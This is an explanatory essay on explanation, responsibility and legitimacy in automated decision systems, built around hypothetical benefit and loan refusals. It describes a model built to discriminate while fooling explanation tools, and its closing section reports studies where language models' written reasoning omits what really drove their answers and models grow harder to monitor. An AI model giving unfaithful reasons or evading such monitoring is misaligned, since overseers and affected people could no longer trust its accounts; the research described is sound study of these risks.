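# Explanation, Responsibility and Public Legitimacy in Opaque and Agent-Based AI Decision Systems

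## Explanation, responsibility and legitimacy in automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that scores or sorts people, makes decisions about them, or recommends decisions for someone to confirm. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, French universities use them to fill places, and public offices use them to flag doubtful claims. Most of these systems only recommend decisions, as Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, but the outcome is no less serious for the person affected.

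The debate about these systems uses terms from computer science, law, moral philosophy and political theory, and their meanings change between fields. Some writers use "explanation" for an account that describes a decision, others for one that defends it. "Accountable" can mean blameworthy, legally liable, or only obliged to answer questions. A hypothetical case helps to keep these meanings apart.

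Leila Marsh rents a flat, works irregular hours and claims housing benefit from her city's benefits office. An AI agent gathers her documents and fills in a summary. A scoring model, which the office licenses from a vendor, uses the figures in the summary to estimate the probability that the claim is invalid. The office refuses claims that score above 0.6 if an official approves the refusal. Marsh's claim scores 0.7. An official opens the file, looks at the summary and the score, and approves the refusal. Nobody notices that the agent could not find a recent payslip and took Marsh's income from a return that a former employer filed before she lost that job. The vendor is called the provider of the model, and the office is called its deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

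### Three sources of opacity

Marsh receives a letter with the result and no reasons. To her it is a black-box system, because she cannot follow the path from input to output. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced this kind of opacity to secrecy, lack of expertise and the complexity of the model itself. The vendor keeps the model's workings secret to protect its business, and the office may prefer secrecy too, so that claimants cannot tailor their answers. Neither Marsh nor the official reads code, so disclosure alone would not help them understand the decision. And if the model combines hundreds of variables through many thousands of learned parameters, even the vendor's engineers, who can inspect every number in it, may be unable to say in ordinary terms why this claim came out at 0.7.

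A remedy for one source of opacity may not help with another. A court can order the vendor to hand over its code, and an adviser can read technical documents on Marsh's behalf, but neither overcomes the model's complexity. To address that, the office needs either a model simple enough to read, which Tajouri and colleagues class as explanation by design, or a post-hoc explanation, which approximates a complex model after the fact and may therefore misstate it.

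### Explaining a decision and explaining a system

An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced a particular output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that the word is ambiguous in everyday use. People explain how to bake a cake by giving general rules, but someone who asks about a decision usually wants the reasons for that one outcome. Computer scientists make the same distinction between global explanations, which describe the behaviour of a whole model, and local explanations, which deal with a single output.

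One common local explanation, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the credit for the score. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate it with a bank loan, in this notation:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the score for person x, φ₀ is the model's average output over all cases, and each φᵢ is the amount by which input i raises or lowers the score. For Marsh the sum might be 0.30 (the average claim) + 0.35 (income) + 0.10 (irregular hours) − 0.05 (complete rent records) = 0.70. A global explanation of the same model would average the absolute value of income's contribution across all claims. An auditor can use that average to see how much income affects scores in general, but it is of little use to Marsh, because an input with a large average contribution may hardly matter in a particular case.

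Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases led to different decisions. Marsh would benefit most from an answer to the second question, which is called a counterfactual explanation. In her case, the score would have fallen below 0.6 if the file had contained her true income.

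Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a decision-maker owes an explanation only when the decision affects someone else, when discovering an error could lead to something useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. They limit the obligation because explanations take time that people could spend on other work. Marsh's case easily meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder. Her best reason to suspect an error is the outdated income figure, which she cannot find without seeing the file. Until then she can point only to an outcome that makes no sense to her, or to some interest the office has in refusing valid claims. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept either as a reason for suspicion, and where a legal right to an explanation exists, she may not need to make the argument.

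### What an AI agent adds

The attribution assigns half of Marsh's score to income. It does not show that the income figure was out of date, because an explanation of a model takes the model's inputs as given. Here, an AI agent supplied those inputs.

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through several steps and uses tools. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives booking trips, debugging code and negotiating purchases as examples. Programmers write the steps of an ordinary document-collection program beforehand. It requests a payslip and a tenancy agreement, and if either is missing, it sends the claimant a letter. The agent instead has a goal, such as "complete the income section of this file", and access to various registers. When no payslip turned up, it searched the employers'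 returns, found a figure and entered it. Nobody at the office or the vendor wrote that step or approved it in advance. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) says that many modern agents analyse new situations and take actions that no one had previously defined.

The official approved the refusal, but the choice that decided the case was made several steps earlier, without approval. Burke (2026), a British civil servant, argues in the essay *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI* that this chain of unapproved steps distinguishes agents from older automation. Burke worries that when such systems assess eligibility for public services and a pattern of disadvantage appears, there may be no single decision to challenge. Marsh is in a better position if the agent kept a log, because one identifiable step went wrong. Without a log, her position is much worse. It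 may also be worse in a multi-agent system, where agents pass work and messages to one another and an early mistake can reach the file through many exchanges.

### Explanation and justification

Suppose there is a log, and the office tells Marsh about the missing payslip, the old return and the 0.35 that the income figure added to her score. That explanation would be complete and accurate, and it would also show that the refusal was wrong.

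A justification consists of reasons showing that a decision was right or lawful. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation reports what actually happened in the decision process, whereas a justification offers reasons that the affected person can find reasonable even when the outcome goes against them. A letter stating that the city caps income so that limited money reaches the poorest households would help justify the rule. It would not explain how the office arrived at Marsh's income, and it could not justify applying the cap to a salary she no longer earns. The distinction is easy to lose, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues refer in passing to the "reasons or justifications" for an outcome as if the terms were interchangeable.

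French university admissions suggest that explaining a decision and defending it as lawful may not persuade applicants that it is legitimate. The national platform, Parcoursup, matches applicants to places, and those without a place lodge around 23,000 appeals a year with regional commissions. The authorities can explain the matching algorithm and argue that it complies with the law. According to Tajouri and colleagues, neither answer addresses the complaint, because many applicants believe that a good school record should earn them the course they want, and standardised replies never address that belief. Their evidence, which consists of surveys and testimony collected by others, makes this mismatch plausible, but they did not test whether applicants would accept better replies.

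Scholars disagree about what a justification needs. Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer require an external standard, such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues build on their work but drop that requirement and look instead to the recipient's reasoned agreement. In their own example, an employer who rejects applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood can claim to be supporting the local economy, and the claim may persuade people while hiding the real motive. It therefore seems safer to reserve "justification" for reasons that do support the decision, and to treat their persuasiveness separately.

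### Causal, legal and moral responsibility

Once Marsh knows what went wrong, she may want to know who is responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in splitting that question into parts.

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In this case, the set contains the old return, the agent's search, the vendor's model, the cut-off of 0.6 and the official's approval. Each is a cause because the others would not suffice without it. An AI system can be a cause in this sense, as can a natural event such as a storm.

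Legal responsibility, or liability, means that a person or organisation can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. The main route to liability in common-law countries is negligence. Marsh would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues leave out public law, which governs public bodies. It would probably matter more to her, because an appeal tribunal can often overturn a refusal without finding anyone negligent.

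A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it, could in practice have acted otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. To be blamed, they must also have failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The official could have withheld approval but had no sign that the income figure was out of date. The vendor's engineers never saw the claim. The manager who gave the agent access to employers' returns might well have foreseen that some records would be out of date.

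The official's case also depends on what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a job. They hold that a role should be clear, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If the office allows ninety seconds per file, the duty to check every refusal is not achievable, and blaming the official for a poor check looks unfair.

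The inquiry into moral and legal responsibility excludes the model and the agent. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion by arguing that the systems lack consciousness or understanding. If no human meets the conditions for responsibility either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

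### Accountability and the problem of many hands

Being responsible for an outcome differs from having to answer for it. A director may have to defend a refusal in which she played no part, while the person who caused it never hears of the complaint. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, thought "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower use of the word. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

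For Marsh, the obvious forum is the appeal tribunal. The office must explain to the tribunal how it reached the refusal and justify it, and the tribunal can overturn the decision. Publishing the model's documentation on the office's website would only provide transparency, which Bovens regards as a precondition of accountability but not sufficient for it, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what is published. Accountability also requires the possibility of consequences, though these can be informal, such as damaging publicity. The vendor may be outside this relationship entirely, answerable under its contract to the office but not to Marsh.

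A forum often cannot tell which actor to hold to account. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, recounts that the problem arises in companies where no single person makes all the development decisions, among teams that write separate parts of a product, between programs that depend on other programs, and between software and the hardware it runs on. It also arises in machine learning, because developers often start from a model that another company trained and that many people helped to build.

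A forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, or its most senior official, or every member alike, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, though it requires the forum to find out who did what. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argues that the search for individuals often fails because people describe the outcome too broadly. Perhaps no one person caused the environmental harm of an oil spill, but someone may have skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. In Marsh's case, too many people had a part in refusing her benefit to single one out, but one person may have let the agent use employers' returns without checking their date. Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of the individual faults behind it.

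### Two senses of legitimacy

Suppose Marsh never appeals. The letter is polite and carries an official's signature, and she believes the office is entitled to decide. The office then has perceived legitimacy. This is the descriptive sense of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority depends on people's belief in it. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it in fact has the right to decide, whatever people believe.

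The right to decide and claimants' belief in that right can each exist without the other. If the law required the city council to authorise automated scoring and the council never did so, the office would have no right to refuse claims in this way, but claimants who did not know of the omission might go on accepting its letters. Claimants might also stop believing in the office's right to judge them after a newspaper reported a scandal over a similar system abroad, even if the council had properly authorised the scoring, officials read every file with care, and the tribunal corrected mistakes promptly. On most theories, the office would still have the right to decide.

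An institution can also be legitimate in the normative sense without deciding every case correctly. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, since legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice. The office would not lose its authority because of one wrong refusal by itself. How much justification legitimate power requires is harder to settle. Timcke (2025), a researcher on technology and politics, counts "sufficient justification" among the conditions of legitimate decision-making, alongside equality before the law and the consent of the governed, and argues that opaque AI agents undermine it.

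The political theorist David Beetham argued, against Weber, that people's belief in the legitimacy of power is not enough to make it legitimate; the power must also be justifiable in terms of their beliefs. Suppose claimants think a person should read a file properly before refusing anyone, and accept the office's refusals because they assume this happens. If the official spends only a few seconds on each file, the office could not justify its practice by the claimants' own standards, and they accept its decisions only because they do not know how it makes them.

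## What explanations of a scoring model show and what they leave out

The attribution for Leila Marsh's refusal assigned 0.35 of the 0.70 score to her income. Someone had to choose how to calculate that figure, and another reasonable method could have produced a different one. A simple credit score with two inputs shows why.

Ana Keller applies for a loan. The bank's model starts every applicant at 50 points and deducts 20 for arrears (missed payments on earlier debts), 10 for a recent move, and 15 more if both apply. The pass mark is 35. Keller's file contains arrears and a recent move, so she scores 5 and the bank refuses her. She would have scored 40 with the move alone and 30 with the arrears alone. She did move house in the spring, but the arrears belong to another Ana Keller, whose record a credit agency attached to the wrong file.

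### Feature attribution with Shapley values

The deductions of 20 and 10 are easy to assign. The extra 15 is harder, because it arises only when both inputs are present. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory: how to divide the winnings of a team whose members achieve more together than alone. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted his rule to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The inputs take the place of the team members, and the score takes the place of the winnings. The calculation brings in the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score each time a given input enters:

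φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every S ⊆ N∖{i}

N is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of inputs without input i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference (baseline) values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The baseline is an applicant with no arrears and no recent move, who scores 50. Adding the arrears first lowers the score from 50 to 30, a change of −20. Adding them after the move lowers it from 40 to 5, a change of −35. The attribution to arrears is the average, −27.5. Adding the move lowers the score by 10 points if it comes first and by 25 if it comes second, so its attribution is −17.5. The two attributions sum to −45, the full difference between 50 and 5. Together, the arrears and the move lower the score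 by 15 points more than their separate effects combined, and averaging splits those 15 points equally between them.

Without the arrears, Keller would score 40 and pass. She might wrongly conclude that she would still fail, because adding the 27.5 points attributed to the arrears back to her 5 points gives only 32.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists this among the common misreadings. It explains that an attribution is an average over several comparisons and does not predict what happens when one input changes.

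### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a more direct answer in 2017. Their method searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would flip the decision. For Keller, the search looks for an altered file x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 35

where x is her actual file and f is the bank's model. Removing the arrears alone gives 40, a pass. Removing the move alone gives 30, a fail. Removing both also passes but changes more than necessary. The explanation is therefore that Keller would have got the loan if her file had contained no arrears.

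The method only requires running the model, so the bank can keep the model's workings secret. A person with no training can understand the result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, think the EU Court of Justice had this kind of explanation in mind in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment on credit scoring.

Keller would learn from the attributions that her move accounts for 17.5 of the 45 points she lost, or 39 per cent. The counterfactual is also accurate, but she would not learn from it that the move counted at all. It is more useful for deciding what to do before applying again, while the attributions are more useful to someone who suspects that the bank penalises tenants, who tend to move more often than owners.

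As in Marsh's case, both calculations take the file as given, so neither can detect that the arrears are someone else's. Keller might, because she has never missed a payment and any mention of arrears should alarm her. Huang and Grote (2026) describe a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is wrong. An explanation that names the debt ratio would alert the applicant, because she can work out the true ratio herself. But many changes would reverse a typical refusal, and nothing ensures that the bank reports the one that exposes the error. If Keller's bank also scored income, the smallest change that would reverse her refusal might be a slightly higher salary, and she would never hear about the arrears. Huang and Grote consider it easier and more reliable for the bank to check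 the record with the applicant.

### The choice of baseline

The attributions of −27.5 and −17.5 depend on comparing Keller with someone who has neither arrears nor a recent move. Other comparisons are just as easy to calculate:

| Compared with an applicant who has | That applicant's score | Arrears | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 50 | −27.5 | −17.5 |
| a recent move, no arrears | 40 | −35 | 0 |
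| arrears, no recent move | 30 | 0 | −25 |

All three rows are correct. But with the last baseline, the bank could truthfully report that the arrears contributed nothing, and Keller would lose her only clue. Sarpong and Commey accept that the result depends on the baseline, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. They object to leaving the baseline unstated or presenting one result as the only possible one. Their position seems right for researchers, who can ask for the missing detail, but an applicant who receives a list of factors in a letter may not know that there was a baseline.

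### Disagreement between explanations

SHAP software usually replaces the single baseline with a sample of past cases and averages over them, so a different sample can change the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used five different samples of 100 cases to explain the same decisions by the same trained models. For one refused applicant in German Credit, a research dataset of about 1,000 loans, the first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, current account status and credit history highest.

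The researchers presumably chose that example because it is striking, but they found substantial instability across four datasets and several kinds of model, even for predictions the model made with high confidence. They could not attribute all of it to the samples, because the software has another source of randomness that they did not fully control. Earlier work suggests that larger samples help, but they take longer to run. Even with samples of 100, a single run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

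The ranking also changes with the explanation method. LIME, introduced in 2016, generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, collects the model's scores for them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ordered them differently. LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because it would produce a third that neither method supports. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares explanations on credit data visually, found agreement on loan duration and credit amount. On age, LIME and one version of SHAP agreed, but a second version of SHAP only partly agreed with them. *XALIGN* recommends presenting such cases as uncertain.

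Sarpong and Commey reply that two methods often disagree because they measure different quantities, so a researcher should first check that the baselines and other settings match. This explains much of the disagreement between SHAP and LIME, but less of what Hwang, Lee and colleagues found, because in their study the method and settings stayed the same and only the random draws differed.

Exact calculation would remove the randomness, and it is practical for models built from decision trees, but an exact attribution can still mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is "yes", the output is always 1. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". When both inputs are "yes", only a change to the first could alter the output,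 yet SHAP gives the first input 0 and the second 0.25. SHAP starts from a baseline of 0.75, the average output over all four combinations, and averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if it is added first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is added second, so its average effect is 0.

The example concerns faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) gave exact SHAP five out of five for including the inputs that matter and five for leaving out those that do not. In the two-input example, exact SHAP does neither. The researchers set these marks by their own judgement, revising estimates from ChatGPT. The marks rank the methods against one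 another and do not guarantee that any particular explanation is faithful.

Explanations can also differ because the models do. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the SHAP rankings differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. Two models can agree on who passes while using the inputs differently, and accurate explanations of them should then differ, so these disagreements do not necessarily count against SHAP. But the reason given for a refusal depends partly on which model the bank bought. Keller's arrears might be the main factor in one model and a minor one in another that would also have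 refused her.

### Explanations that suit the provider

A provider with several defensible explanations to choose from can pick the most convenient. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, imagined a lender worried that an explanation would reveal its reliance on age. Without changing the model, they grouped ages into bands before calculating the explanation. For one person in a dataset drawn from a US census survey, age fell from first to fifth in the ranking of features by importance. In some other cases it moved by as much as 20 places. Merging racial categories could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing. Analysts routinely group data like this for innocent reasons, so an auditor would struggle to prove bad intent.

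An older attack goes further and changes the model. LIME and the common version of SHAP test a model on artificial people, whose combinations of details may never occur in reality. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that discriminated against real people but not against the artificial ones, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. Sarpong and Commey recommend testing only with realistic combinations, but generating those requires a second model that someone must also check.

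Counterfactuals can be abused more simply, because a lender or employer can choose which true one to report. Suppose an employer's model would have accepted a rejected candidate if he had one more year of experience, and would also have accepted him if he were white. The employer can report the first fact and omit the second. Huang and Grote argue that the candidate should be able to rely on either, even if the year of experience counts as the smaller change. A model might also penalise a combination of race and sex without penalising either alone, so the number of checks grows quickly, reaching 31 combinations for five protected characteristics.

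*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that a legal duty to give reasons improves decisions mainly because officials take more care over decisions they expect to defend. An explanation that software generates after a score has no such effect on the score, but the paper argues that it is still good at strengthening the decision-maker's authority. If that is right, there is a strong incentive to choose well-behaved explanations. The paper accepts that developers use the same tools to find faults in models, so its objection is to the explanations given to applicants.

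### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Suppose Keller's bank is honest and states its baseline. Three researchers in Munich and Tübingen argue that the usual explanations would still not show whether the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the bank's own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot see the future, so it accepts applicants whose probability of repayment exceeds a threshold τ. Let p(x) be the true probability for someone with Keller's true details x. The bank has only an estimate p̂ and the details on file, x̃. By its own standard, it has wrongly refused her if

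p̂(x̃) ≤ τ although p(x) > τ

People often look for such errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, a counterfactual might show that a nearly identical applicant would have passed, while common sense suggests that the bank should treat the two alike. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict means the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant, but not necessarily about her. In their example, the model has one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. For values of x below 0.5, the model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while a neighbour at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. Both have a true probability well below 0.5, so the bank was right to refuse the applicant and should have refused the neighbour too.

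They prove comparable results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for simple rules under which the decision stays the same. They also trained a model on the German Credit data and found a refused applicant who would have been accepted by asking for 1,382 instead of 1,344. Asking for more money should not help, so the model is flawed, but this does not show that the applicant would have repaid. The model was a decision tree that they deliberately allowed to overfit, so the case illustrates the logic but is little evidence of how often lenders' models behave this way.

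The proofs do not cover SHAP, but SHAP's attributions cannot answer the question either. With the same baseline, they are −27.5 and −17.5 whether the arrears are Keller's or her namesake's.

How much this matters depends on what an explanation has to achieve. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask for enough to start a review, which requires only a serious possibility of error. Keller can meet that lower standard as soon as she learns that her application was rejected because of arrears.

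She may even be able to meet the higher one. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an applicant should win if she proves that a recorded value is wrong and that the correct value would have changed the decision, assuming the model is otherwise sound. The bank can hardly dispute that assumption while it relies on the model. A letter from the credit agency would prove that the value is wrong, and the counterfactual, 40 points without the arrears, proves that correcting it would have changed the decision. The counterfactual proves this only because the change it describes happens to correct the wrong entry, but the example shows that an explanation can supply part of a successful challenge.

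Discrimination is another exception. The paper sets moral objections aside and considers only whether the bank has estimated repayment correctly. If a model would have accepted an applicant had she been white, she has a complaint whether or not she would have repaid. Huang and Grote think such a counterfactual may be sufficient by itself, though they acknowledge that the law on proxies for race, such as postcodes, is complicated.

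Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that, instead of giving standard explanations, lenders let applicants see their data, try other values in the model, and submit evidence that the model did not use. Keller's case directly supports the first two. They also recommend that lenders disclose how often equally good models give an applicant different results, but their argument for this is weaker. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse Keller and 30 accept her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. But if refusal is the right answer, all 70 refusing models are correct, including the one the bank used. The split would show Keller that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a fair grievance, but it would not show that the refusal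 was a mistake.

Access to the model also creates risks, because someone who made enough queries could reconstruct it or infer personal information about the people in its training data. Huang and Grote would therefore limit the number of queries and provide case workers to help applicants choose them. For an error like the one in Keller's file, a copy of the file would be simpler to provide than either measure.

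### Models that people can read

The bank's rule for Keller fits in one sentence. With that sentence and her file, she could work out the counterfactual herself, and nobody would have to choose a baseline. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for using interpretable models like this one for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it misleads in the other 10 per cent, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

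The argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler formula. Counterfactuals have a different problem, which is that they are incomplete, but the argument is weaker against them because anyone with access to the model can run the altered file through it and check the result.

Rudin also denied that complexity adds much accuracy when the inputs are meaningful categories such as income or past debts. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences. It predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that draws on more than 130 items. In 2019 her group reported that a readable credit model was nearly as accurate as the best black boxes on loan data from the scoring company FICO. Wrong entries are also easier to spot in a short list of inputs.

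Others expect a larger loss of accuracy. Bauer and colleagues say that flexible models often predict better as the number of inputs grows. They suggest, but do not measure, that this could help people without an ordinary credit history, such as recent immigrants, whom a short scorecard might refuse. Some evidence for the general point comes from 2015, when Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared many methods on credit data. They found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted better than logistic regression, the traditional readable choice.

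In the German Credit models that Freiesleben and colleagues trained, a tree three levels deep was right in 73 per cent of cases and a much deeper one in 68 per cent. The deeper tree overfitted and did worse than approving everyone, which would have been right in 70 per cent of cases because that is the share of good risks in the dataset. The comparison gives Rudin's position little support, because it is weak evidence about how a well-built complex model would perform.

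The accuracy gap varies by dataset, so Rudin's practical proposals are more persuasive than a general claim that there is none. She suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs as well, or at least requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The pairs of models that Thackshanaramana studied lend this some support. Where a complex model and a readable one make the same decisions, the bank loses no accuracy by choosing the one Keller can follow.

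A readable model would still have refused Keller, because the arrears would have been on her file. Rudin's argument is also harder to extend to systems that work with free text. No model simple enough to read can do the work of the AI agent that summarised Marsh's documents. People who want to know why such an agent acted as it did often read its written reasoning instead.

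## Whether a language model's stated reasons explain its decisions

Unlike a scoring model, a language model can give reasons for a decision in ordinary English. Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads Leila Marsh's file, recommends a refusal and writes that her income is above the limit. Marsh can understand that reason without knowing anything about baselines, and a conscientious official might have given the same one. But it explains the refusal only if the income figure led the model to recommend it.

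Many researchers assume that a language model's stated reasons explain its decisions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about models that reason in writing. About 22 per cent of the papers relied on the written reasoning as an account of what happened inside the model. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 (40 per cent) did.

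### Reasoning before the answer and accounts given afterwards

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If the office asks for reasoning before a recommendation, the reasoning becomes part of that earlier text and can change the recommendation. Computer scientists call such reasoning chain-of-thought. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 might write that the third side is 13 and then use that number to reach 30.

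If the office asks for the recommendation first, reasons that the model writes later cannot have influenced it. They may still be accurate, but the model can also produce them from the file and the outcome alone. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the process resembled looking up a stored answer for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had reached the sum, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, but the model did not mention the step that resembled a lookup.

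Reasoning written before an answer can affect it, but doesn't have to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and correct them without acknowledging the change. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates a triangle's third side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later. A careful reader would notice that discrepancy, but no reader could detect a shortcut the model left out, because the remaining text can be coherent without it.

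Barez and colleagues consider written reasoning faithful if the answer really depends on its steps and those steps include every critical factor, though they need not record every internal calculation. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but they concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, so soundness seems to belong with justification rather than faithfulness. Ease of reading is also separate from faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether any needed step is missing, but explicitly does not treat those scores as a measure of faithfulness.

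### The hint test

Nobody can yet read a large model's computation in full and compare it with the reasons. Researchers instead plant a cause of their own in the input and check whether the reasons mention it. The benefits office could run the test like this:

1. Give the model a claim and record its recommendation.
2. Add a line that has no bearing on entitlement, such as a colleague's remark that the claim is probably invalid. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used the wording "I think the answer is …, but I'm not sure."
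3. Run the claim again. If the recommendation stays the same, set the case aside. If it changes from approval to refusal, the remark probably caused the change, though the office should repeat both runs because a model's answers can vary by chance.
4. Read the reasoning in the cases that changed, and count how many mention the remark.

If the remark changes 40 of 200 recommendations and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40, the reasoning includes the real cause in 25 per cent of the changed cases.

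Early tests found that language models' stated reasons often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on later questions where B was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on one set of tasks, and the models' explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic inserted an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

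Barez and colleagues report other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a hint might draw the model towards an answer that it then works out properly, leaving the written steps incomplete but not invented. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. The omission would still matter to someone in Marsh's position, who would want to know that a colleague's passing remark had tipped the decision. The tests also detect only influences that somebody thought to plant, so a model that mentions every hint may still omit the influence of a claimant's neighbourhood.

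### Evidence from late 2026

Newer models can do much more without writing anything down than the models in those early tests. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without any written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

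Other estimates support this. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks from different fields. It found that, without chain-of-thought reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks.

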